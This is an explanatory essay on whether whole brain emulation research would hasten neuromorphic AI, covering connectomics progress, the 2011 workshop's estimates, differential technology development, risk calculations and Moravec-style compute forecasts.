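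The general knowledge gained from emulation research might still be of little use for AI. A model that predicts a synapse's strength from its size and proteins helps someone interpret a scan, but an engineer building an artificial network has no proteins to measure and can set the strengths by training. The plan therefore makes it very likely that general knowledge will come before a human emulation, but less likely that this knowledge will be useful for AI.

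Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data, training the uncertain parts of a model until the whole model behaves sensibly. The post argues that this would make the model more capable but not much more faithful to the original brain, because it is easier to find a component that works than to find the one a human brain uses. A project that relied heavily on this method would be building neuromorphic AI, even if its goal was brain emulation.

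Secrecy could prevent emulation research from bringing brain-like AI first, even if the knowledge were useful. A single closed project might keep its partial results to itself until the emulation was finished. The post argues that a project of this size would be unlikely to avoid leaks for so many years, and notes that people change jobs and that merely knowing something can be done helps others do it. Szilard had a similar problem with fission in 1939, when one laboratory in Paris defeated a secrecy agreement among several others. An emulation project could control its own staff, but not other neuroscientists working on the same circuits.

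### What a wiring map reveals

Most progress toward emulation so far has been in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that such maps would do little to bring brain-like AI closer. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms. A map of an adult cortex mostly records what the algorithm has learned, much as the numbers inside a trained AI model do, and gives only indirect evidence of how the learning happened.

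A map of a brain's wiring is less useful than a copy of a trained AI model's weights. Someone with the weights could run the model, but a wiring map leaves out much of what determines a neuron's behaviour. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about a proposal for fast emulation, points out that neurons with similar shapes and connections may respond differently because their membranes contain different proteins. The participant gives a roughly 70% chance that measuring these proteins will be a serious obstacle, and a roughly 30% chance that glia, another type of brain cell, will be one.

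Byrnes adds that neuroscientists have already published a vast number of papers on the structure of the cortex. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he says that the cortex is fairly uniform, so small laboratories can learn most of what there is to know about a typical patch without mapping the whole cortex. He expects maps to help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons involved in innate drives such as hunger and sociability. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate covering them all would take centuries.

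His argument depends on the cortex being as uniform as he thinks. If the way regions learn differs in important ways, a complete map could reveal variations that small samples miss. But research on the worm *C. elegans* supports his main point. Researchers published a map of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still can't use the map to reproduce how the worm learns.

Byrnes also objects to the idea that copied components are dangerous in themselves. He says the fastest modern computer could not run even the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it had to simulate the chip transistor by transistor. Recreating the game requires understanding its logic, which a perfect model of a transistor doesn't contain. Similarly, a perfect model of a neuron might not help anyone build a mind.

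This objection weakens one link by suggesting that an accurate model of a single neuron, which counts as a partial brain emulation in the post, would not help AI developers much. It strengthens the other by implying that nobody can emulate a brain efficiently by copying components alone, so a successful project would have to learn the logic first. The comparison with a chip is imperfect, because nothing in evolution required the brain's components and algorithms to be as separate as a chip's. Some of the logic of learning may lie in how individual synapses change.

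Byrnes accepts Bostrom's conclusion about emulation projects as a whole. He expects that anybody who tries to emulate a brain will come to understand its learning algorithms well enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody will then build it before the emulation is ready. The post concedes that its argument isn't mainly about projects that only map connections. It argues that a project that eventually produces a true human emulation must have had powerful partial results some time before. The two sides therefore disagree more about which research creates the coupling than about whether the coupling exists.

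"Some time before" could mean ten years or ten days, so the length of L_E matters. Byrnes gives several reasons why an emulation might take years longer than brain-like AI even with a complete human wiring map already in storage:

- Engineers may find it natural to implement the brain's algorithms quite differently on a chip, and an emulation would then need a person's memories translated into the new form.
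- AI developers can replace parts they don't understand with artificial ones.
- An emulation may need biological data that the map leaves out.
- An adult brain has adapted to a particular body and may cope badly without it.

The second reason seems the strongest, because it would apply to almost any account of how brains work. A neuromorphic AI can be useful with only some of the parts that make a person behave as they do, while an emulation needs all of them, and the last few may be very hard to get right.

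Byrnes nevertheless thinks that having a brain map early could allow emulation to arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AI. Early mapping would leave less work to do once researchers understood the brain's learning algorithms, though it would not delay that understanding. In 2023 he hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and of human brains in the 2030s.

### The rules of learning

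The knowledge that would help AI developers most is probably also the hardest for an emulation project to obtain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes how a neuron responds to signals within milliseconds from how its connections change over hours and days. Scientists understand the fast responses fairly well. They know much less about the slow changes, which depend on gene activity and protein production. Their best imaging methods destroy the tissue, so they cannot watch the same synapses change over time.

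Most existing brain models keep the connections fixed, which avoids the problem. Such a model may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but can't form lasting memories. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* compares a hypothetical human emulation of this kind to a person who lasts one minute, and guesses that it would be about as useful as a modern language model. An emulation project that stopped there would give AI developers little that they don't already have.

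To learn the rules by which neurons change, researchers could grow them in a dish, stimulate them and measure their chemistry at set times. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need.

This work is largely independent of scanning, so a project could do it last, leaving others less time to exploit the results before the emulation was finished. But a team that scanned first might discover only after destroying a brain that it had failed to record something essential. Tests on mice would reduce this risk, but they would require at least a rough version of the learning rules, so some of the useful knowledge would still appear before a human emulation.

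### Whether AI developers would use the knowledge

The second link requires AI developers to want what neuroscience offers, and the historical evidence for that is mixed. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of neurons. In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small parts of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on their findings in 1980, and its general design survives in the networks that transformed image recognition after 2012. These contributions were important, but they were broad principles that researchers found by recording individual cells, without needing an emulation.

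Much of modern AI did not come from neuroscience. Engineers train nearly all large neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, and neuroscientists still dispute whether brains do anything similar. Ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience, as when researchers in the 1990s used a learning algorithm from AI to explain the activity of neurons that release dopamine.

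*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* concedes that little seems to have flowed from neuroscience to AI. It attributes this to neuroscience being hard and not having got very far, which has left AI developers little to take. Another explanation is that AI developers don't need the brain's methods because other methods work at least as well on computers. These explanations lead to different forecasts, since only the first implies that AI developers will take more from neuroscience as it improves.

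We can't decide between them from the history so far. Neuroscientists have greatly improved their wiring maps since 2017 without any obvious effect on leading AI systems, but if Byrnes is right, this doesn't count against the post, because wiring maps are the wrong kind of knowledge to test. Nobody has yet worked out the cortex's learning algorithm, so we don't know how eagerly AI developers would adopt it.

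Investors evidently think brain-like AI could be valuable. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company developing AI models inspired by the human brain. Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. The company says it aims to use much less power than large language models do, and that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information.

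The forum post quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants to collect brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". If emulation researchers found part of that algorithm, Flourish would have the money, staff and a strong reason to use it. This is good evidence that at least one group would promptly try to apply the finding, though not that the group would succeed.

Flourish also weakens the case for blaming emulation research for brain-like AI, because the company can study brains without an emulation project. If it finds the algorithm itself, a later emulation project will have less to reveal, and the post accepts that emulation research would then do little further harm. But it argues that until then, an ambitious emulation project could still find things that ordinary neuroscience would miss, because researchers would have to explain the parts of the brain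 that produce intelligence. The size of this effect is unclear, especially now that a well-funded company is looking for the same thing.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made much more progress in mapping brains than in using those maps to simulate them. The table combines findings from Zanichelli and colleagues with later ones from Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026).

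| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | About 300 | Complete for about ten worms | Basic movement, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain | Female brain in 2024, male brain and nerve cord in 2026 | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Some eye and swimming responses |
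| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Single regions |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Whole-brain simulations with largely guessed wiring |

The map of the male fly, published in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* calls it the first finished map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord. Biologists can now look for differences between the sexes that might explain courtship and fighting.

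A group at the University of California, Berkeley published the best-known fly model in 2024, using the earlier map of the female brain. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But Schons notes that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and that the model did not fly, learn or court. It was a partial brain emulation of a simple behaviour, and it is hard to see how an AI developer would profit from it.

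Human-scale simulations are much less faithful than smaller ones. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, for about five minutes of brain time. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The simulation tested computing capacity and could not have revealed how a human brain works.

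Researchers now mainly lack data about what neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Schons blames some of the slow progress with worms on their movement, since a crawling worm bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The long history of worm research is therefore stronger evidence that a wiring map is insufficient than that emulation is impossible.

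Schons gives an optimistic forecast of a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would represent a generic brain. An emulation that behaves like a particular person would take longer still. Even on the optimistic forecast, partial results would have decades to reach AI developers before the first human emulation.

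### AI as a precursor of emulation

AI is already helping researchers map brains, so brain emulation now depends partly on AI. Deep learning began to speed up neuron tracing substantially in 2017, according to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, and this proofreading has been the most expensive step. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map would cost another $7–21 billion.

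Google has since released PATHFINDER, an AI tool that, according to Schons, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing the Wellcome estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million. Other researchers are labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make neurons easier to tell apart, and expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. Schons thinks that with these advances, researchers could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in his essay he estimates that the first such map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

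Emulating a human brain needs automation even more. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year's full-time work for some 150 million people. Even if the work were cut 80-fold, it would take nearly two million people a year. In practice, good image-tracing AI therefore has to come before human brain emulation.

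That kind of AI is narrow, so needing it does not mean that emulation needs human-level AI. The same post separately predicts that human-level AI will arrive first because its development is much further along. Emulation might then follow after a year or more. The post allows 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons behave, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months, with little allowance for failed attempts. If this is right, emulation is an application of advanced AI, and Bostrom's order is reversed.

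Schons is more sceptical about how far AI can speed up the work, because chemical reactions and handling tissue take time however good the planning is. The emulation dialogue suggests that AI will help most with image analysis, then with modelling how neurons behave, then with microscope design, and least with manufacturing and maintaining the equipment.

This ranking counts against the hope that AI will help emulation arrive first. Modelling is the stage most likely to produce reusable knowledge, and AI would speed it up before it sped up the physical work of scanning a human brain. The knowledge would arrive earlier, but much of the remaining work would take as long as before, so L_E would be longer. A project that already had a stored human scan would avoid this problem.

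### What the success of deep learning implies

The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from deep learning and not from attempts to emulate brains, so people did not have to come close to emulation before they could build powerful AI. Bostrom never claimed otherwise, and treated synthetic AI as a separate route that might well be faster. He was concerned with what would happen if people pushed hard for emulation, and nobody has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even if neighbouring fields are included. We cannot infer from such a small effort what a large one would have produced.

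Whether neuromorphic AI has arrived before emulation also depends on how one classifies deep learning. Deep learning networks borrow the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections from the brain, so under a broad definition they are neuromorphic, and neuromorphic AI came first, as Bostrom feared. But emulation research did not produce deep learning, so this is not evidence of a coupling. Under a stricter definition, which requires working principles discovered by studying brains in detail, nobody has yet built a powerful neuromorphic AI.

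Experts had favoured other routes for some time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46% of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. So far, the most-cited authors' view has been the more accurate of the two.

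Deep learning has mainly made the coupling matter less. Knowledge of the brain can speed up AI only by adding something developers lack, and they lack less each year. In 2023 Byrnes expected large language models to level off before they could radically transform the world, which would leave the brain's learning algorithm extremely valuable. AI progress has shown little sign of levelling off since. But brains still learn from far less data than language models and use less energy, so developers may still gain from copying them.

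Flourish could provide a partial test. If a principle that its scientists found in the brain makes its models learn or run much more efficiently, that would be good evidence for the second link. It wouldn't test the first link, because the company would have found the principle without trying to emulate anyone's brain.

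## Deciding what to speed up when technologies come together

A funder who knows that two technologies are coupled can try to influence when they arrive, as well as predict it. Bostrom proposed differential technology development as a guide to such choices in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen quotes at length. He doubted that bans could completely stop a technology from being developed, but thought people could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance ahead of biological weapons.

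In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the principle in terms of how technologies affect each other, and Sandberg adopts their wording: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Sandberg describes three ways one technology can make another less risky. It can modify the dangerous technology, as the electronic locks fitted to American nuclear weapons from the 1960s did. It can protect people without changing the dangerous technology, as seat belts do. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as clean energy replaces fossil fuels.

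One of his clearest examples is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are trying to replace it first. Their work does little to help anyone build a quantum computer, so they can hurry without much worry about side effects.

### Judging the whole package

Coupling makes it harder to choose which technologies to speed up, because speeding up a desirable technology also speeds up its necessary precursors and anything else people can build from them. The desirable technology may also have unwelcome uses of its own. A funder therefore has to judge the combined effects of all these technologies.

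Researchers have proposed, for example, self-spreading vaccines for wild animals that carry dangerous diseases. An engineered virus would carry the vaccine from animal to animal, so the developers would have to learn how to make such a virus spread. Sandberg suggests that vaccines delivered without a virus could achieve the same result with less risk. A funder who compared only the intended results would miss this difference in risk.

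People can also fail to notice what a technology will bring with it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his results secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in designing a stealth bomber. So Sandberg expects differential technology development to work best when a technology's effects are mainly direct. He is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies and those with long chains of effects, which include AI and knowledge of the brain.

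Bostrom's 2002 paper already included a case where a coupling could change the recommended order. He wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology because superintelligence could help people defend against nanotechnology. But he allowed an exception if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading (emulating a human mind), because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

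Nielsen suspects few people would still count work on superintelligence as differential technology development, and he thinks the category may be too vague. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may encourage its owner to strike first. Some people tell him brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others say they are obviously dangerous because governments or companies could use them to control people. Such disagreements would remain even if everyone knew exactly which technologies were coupled.

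### The 2011 workshop

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) described an informal poll taken at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of participants thought whole brain emulation would allow a safer route to human-level AI. After the 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a two-day workshop that advised against accelerating emulation technology.

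These results are compatible. The 2009 poll was about how good it would be for emulation to come first. The 2011 workshop also considered what would happen if people tried to make it come first, and the attempt might well produce something else.

The organisers treated the 2011 meeting as an expert elicitation, in which participants weighed the considerations and estimated probabilities. They presented the outcome as the group's best guess so far and acknowledged "many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation". By 2011 the institute was mainly concerned with the risks of advanced AI, so the participants it gathered were not a random sample of experts.

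The group thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation, and a secondary account puts its estimate at 85%. The group also gave only a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if synthetic AI came first, whether or not its designers had aimed for safety. Because this default route looked so bad, the danger of neuromorphic AI was not enough to rule out speeding up emulation.

The participants thought that speeding up emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier arrival would make a good outcome less likely, other things being equal. The report called this effect on timing the most important tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were fairly evenly balanced.

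The same reasoning counts against accelerating synthetic AI, as researchers at the institute accepted. It can even count against some work on AI safety, because a better theory of how a machine should make decisions might help someone build a safe AI but might also help someone else get an unsafe one to work.

### The break-even point

A simple calculation shows how much an 85% chance of the wrong result matters. Compared with not pushing, let a successful emulation gain G, let neuromorphic AI arriving first cost L, and let p be the probability of that bad result. If these are the only two possibilities, pushing pays when

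(1 − p)G > pL, or G/L > p/(1 − p).

If p is 0.85, G has to be more than about 5.7 times L. This threshold is sensitive to p, falling to about 2.3 times L if p is 0.70 and rising to 19 times L if p is 0.95.

The workshop's 14% gives some idea of whether G could be that large. Suppose synthetic AI would come first if nobody pushed, and measure outcomes only by the chance that things go well. If neuromorphic AI meant certain disaster, L would be 14 percentage points, and emulation would need a 93% chance of going well to justify the push. If neuromorphic AI had a 10% chance of going well, L would be only 4 points, and emulation would need about 37%. So the answer depends heavily on how much worse neuromorphic AI is than synthetic AI, and there is very little evidence about that.

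The calculation's biggest omission is that neuromorphic AI might arrive first even if nobody pushes for emulation. The push is responsible only for the change in its probability. Let Δe be the increase in the chance that emulation comes first, and Δn the increase in the chance that neuromorphic AI does. If G and L now measure how much better or worse each is than synthetic AI, pushing pays when

Δe × G > Δn × L.

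Suppose that with a push, neuromorphic AI would have an 85% chance of coming first and emulation 15%. The table compares two possible worlds without the push.

| First to arrive without a push | Neuromorphic AI likely anyway | Synthetic AI likely |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic AI | 70% | 10% |
| Emulation | 5% | 5% |
| Synthetic AI | 25% | 85% |
| G/L needed for the push to pay | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The same 85% is therefore compatible with a threshold well below or well above 5.7. To decide whether to push, the funder needs to estimate both what will come first and what would have come first without the push.

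Timing adds another term. If bringing everything forward costs T, pushing pays only when

Δe × G − Δn × L > T.

In the first of the two worlds, if G is twice L, the left side comes to 0.05L. A delay worth just a twentieth as much as the difference between synthetic and neuromorphic AI would then be enough to reverse the decision, so timing can act as a tiebreaker even when its effect is small.

T could also be negative, because waiting is dangerous too. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and superintelligence would end that danger, then getting superintelligence ten years earlier avoids a risk of about 1%. Hurrying would still be worse overall if the lost decade of preparation would have improved the odds of a good outcome with AI by more than that. People who care mainly about those now alive have a further reason to hurry, since many will die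 before advanced medicine can save them.

### Why emulations might be safer

G is large only if emulations are much safer than other AI. *Superintelligence 27* summarises three possible advantages that Bostrom considers, along with doubts about each.

People might understand emulations better than synthetic AI, since psychologists have long studied humans. But nobody has studied human minds that have been edited or that run at a thousand times normal speed. Designers could also build a synthetic AI specifically to be easy to understand.

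Emulations might also inherit human values. But reproducing those values may require a more faithful copy than reproducing the ability to do useful work. If so, the first commercially attractive emulations could have human abilities but lack human scruples. Besides, humans often behave badly, and few have ever held as much power as a fast-thinking mind with many copies might.

The third possible advantage is a slower transition, with more time to react. Emulations might be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. But a slower transition also gives more groups time to catch up, and Bostrom thought that competition among several powerful groups could be bad. The reading guide also notes that the arrival of emulation could be unusually abrupt, because a nearly complete emulation may not work at all, while a nearly complete AI usually works, only somewhat less well.

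Salamon's case for emulation relies more on what people could do with it. Because the first emulations would be copies of known people, organisers could choose the candidates in advance and design institutions that gave them good incentives. Many copies of fast emulations could then monitor later AI systems that were less like humans. The emulations would be cheaper than human employees and could keep up with those systems.

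Supporters have added that emulations would reduce the demand for other AI, because they could do much of the same work. But an economy with millions of digital workers would grow faster and build more computers, so total spending on AI might rise even if AI's share of spending fell. Emulations might be able to suffer, and someone who controlled a copy could mistreat it in secret.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds the safety case for emulation weak. It argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that researchers may be able to learn what they need about human values more easily from living people and language models. The second point has become stronger since Bostrom wrote in 2014, when an emulation looked like one of the few ways to get a machine with a detailed grasp of what humans care about. Language models now have much of that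 knowledge. Having it doesn't ensure that a machine will act on it, though, and a faithful copy of a decent person might still be more likely to do so.

### The second transition

Even a successful emulation project would not remove the risk from synthetic AI, because somebody would probably build it later. Bostrom calls this a second transition. If the first transition has a probability r₁ of ending in catastrophe, and the second has a probability r₂ once the first has gone well, the total risk is

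1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk. An emulation transition with a 10% risk followed by an AI transition with a 20% risk gives a total risk of 28%, which is slightly better. If the second risk is 25%, the total is 32.5%, which is worse than going straight to AI. Developing emulation first therefore lowers the total risk only if emulation is safer than AI and also makes the later arrival of AI considerably safer.

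Bostrom gives several reasons why developing brain emulation first might make the later transition to AI safer. That transition should be less explosive, since the world would already have many fast digital minds. Controlling the AI is probably easier if its controllers are closer to it in ability. And the group leading in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI carefully. Salamon adds that emulated researchers could do far more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might work out a theory of safe AI rather than rely on brute force.

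The obvious weakness of the last reason is that emulated researchers could also work on making AI more powerful. If emulation speeds up safety and capability research equally, the race between them takes less calendar time but may end the same way. Emulation helps if the leaders choose to spend their extra thinking time on safety. They might, because a group that already had thousands of fast digital workers would have less to gain from rushing to build AI. But if several groups had emulations, each would again have to worry about the others.

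Eth nevertheless concluded that achieving emulation before synthetic AI would be better. Bostrom was less sure. He thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear once he included the second transition.

Bostrom considered promoting emulation more attractive to people who are pessimistic about humans solving the problem of controlling AI. If going directly to AI has a 14% chance of success, the workshop's figure, then a detour through emulation with a 50% chance at the first transition and a 40% chance at the second is an improvement, because its overall chance is 20%. For someone who gives the direct route an 80% chance, the same detour would cut the chance of success to 20%. He also thought the case for emulation was stronger for people who expect emulation and AI to arrive at nearly the same time, since a modest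 push could then change which came first.

### Pushing on part of the package

A funder can accelerate some parts of emulation more than others. Some parts may help emulation a great deal and AI very little, so speeding them up raises Δe without raising Δn much. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* makes this case for mapping the brain's wiring, while accepting that more time before human-level AI would be very good for safety research. Better models of how neurons learn would be a much worse choice. Eth stresses the importance of nanoscale probes for studying neurons. These would be a better choice than neuron models if emulation needs such fine detail and AI does not.

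An emulation needs all its parts, so a funder who pays only for scanning has to hope that somebody else will supply the neuron models, preferably late. If nobody does, the scans produce no emulation. But if cheap scans persuade others to start early on the models, which are the risky part, the funder has indirectly sped them up.

### Whether such reasoning can be trusted

*Superintelligence 27* warns that the many detailed lines of reasoning in Bostrom's chapter may be brittle. The debate about whether to speed up emulation has repeatedly changed direction as people added considerations. Emulation looks safer than AI, which favours speeding it up. But doing so may produce neuromorphic AI, which counts against it. Neuromorphic AI may come anyway, which weakens that objection, but timing then counts against speeding up emulation again.

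In the worst case, a mistake about any one step reverses the conclusion. If there are k steps, each with an independent probability r of being right, the final recommendation is right with probability

½[1 + (2r − 1)ᵏ].

If a recommendation depends on five steps that are each 80% likely to be right, it will be right only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, even counting the cases where pairs of mistakes cancel out.

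Real arguments are usually less fragile, because the considerations differ in size and a mistake about a minor one changes little. Stopping after the first step would not help, since it would mean relying on the argument that emulation is safer alone, as most participants in the 2009 poll may have done. It is better to prefer actions that still look good if one or two steps turn out to be wrong, and to require a larger expected benefit before acting on a long chain of reasoning.

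Disagreement among funders creates a related problem, which Sandberg calls the unilateralist's curse. If an action is harmful but any one group can take it, the most optimistic group decides for everybody. With ten funders who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging the push to be beneficial, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. An emulation funder who finds that well-informed colleagues have all declined should therefore take their refusal as evidence against going ahead. For a protective technology with few side effects, it helps that one willing funder is enough.

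### Whether one funder can change the order

Large efforts can change which technology comes first, but a small funder might object that one grant will not, so none of this matters to them. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in a contest with other states. In a more peaceful example, decades of persistent support helped to start the fall in solar panel prices, which have dropped by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Few supporters of emulation have comparable resources.

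A small project can still do more harm than good. A grant with a thousandth of the effect of a major programme produces a thousandth of both the benefit and the harm, so the break-even ratio stays the same and the grant is worth making only if the ratio is favourable.

The ratio may be even worse for small projects. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a project that makes serious progress is much more likely to end up in that range. A small project could add to what AI developers know with almost no chance of finishing an emulation, contributing a little to Δn but perhaps almost nothing to Δe. This argument fails if partial results are of little use for AI, in which case a small project mostly risks wasting its money.

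The Foresight Institute held its *Neurotech Workshop 2023* to examine whether emulation could still help with AI safety. The organisers thought the strategy would be viable only if human-level AI did not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up did not introduce other risks. The first condition looks much harder to meet at the end of 2026 than it did then, because AI has advanced so far while most estimates still put emulation decades away.

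*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before human-level AI would reduce existential risk by about three chances in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. It concludes that this is probably not cost-effective. Nearly all the value comes from a scenario in which governments have stopped AI development worldwide for long enough for emulation to mature, and emulations then greatly reduce the risk.

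A moratorium on AI training would give emulation time to arrive first, and it would keep AI developers from immediately using what emulation researchers learned. But developers could use that knowledge once the moratorium ended, or sooner if they broke it. A government that allowed emulation research during the moratorium would therefore have to decide whether to restrict the publication of neuron models as well.

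## Whether cheaper computing reliably brings AI

Long before Bostrom wrote about brain emulation, people expected human-level AI to follow once enough computing power was affordable. This is a coupling claim, although most people who make it do not use the word. It combines both kinds of inference by holding that AI is impossible without a certain amount of computing power, and that somebody will build it soon after that amount becomes affordable.

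Forecasters like the claim because computing power grows fairly steadily. If it doubles every D years, and AI requires an amount R when only C is available, then

years to wait = D × log₂(R / C).

A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings, so with a doubling time of nine months it takes about 15 years to close. Because the date depends on the logarithm of R, even a bad estimate of R can give a tolerable date. A forecaster who puts R a thousand times too low expects AI about 7.5 years too early.

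Choosing the doubling time is harder because several quantities grow at different rates. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. The other rates in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and training runs.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold increase |
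|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that a dollar buys | 1.3× | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 6 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | 4 years |

Training runs have grown faster than computing prices have fallen, mostly because companies have spent more. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the computing used for leading models had doubled every six months for 15 years, while AI companies had tripled their investment in computing each year. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, tripling the spending gives roughly fourfold annual growth, or a doubling every six months. Over a decade at these rates, cheaper hardware would multiply computing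 by about 14, and extra spending would multiply it by about another 59,000.

A forecaster who relies on the recent doubling time is therefore mostly predicting what investors will do, and the prediction can't hold for long. A company that spent $10 billion this year and tripled its spending every year would be spending several times the world's economic output in ten years.

### Matching the brain's speed

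The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took his requirement from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so imitating the retina would take

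1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole of it.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent way to measure that efficiency.

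His estimate had also grown. In the 1970s, according to his page *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used 10¹³ and expected machines to equal humans within 40 years.

Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing to get a date. High-end desktop computers reached about 10⁹ instructions per second at the end of the 1990s, so they had to become 100,000 times faster. That takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years if speed doubles every 18 months. This fits his prediction that cheap machines would have the required power in the 2020s. But in a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. He was evidently allowing for a long lag after the hardware arrived.

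The hardware forecast was very good. In 2022 a gaming graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second, close to his 10¹⁴. The AI forecast now looks too late rather than too early, since AI systems already do much expert intellectual work, though not yet everything a skilled person can do.

This success is weaker evidence for a coupling than it seems. The supercomputer Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ calculations a second in 2005, and nobody who used it came close to human-level AI. One reason is that Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, not to create one. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A machine as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain would need about 160,000 years to do that many operations.

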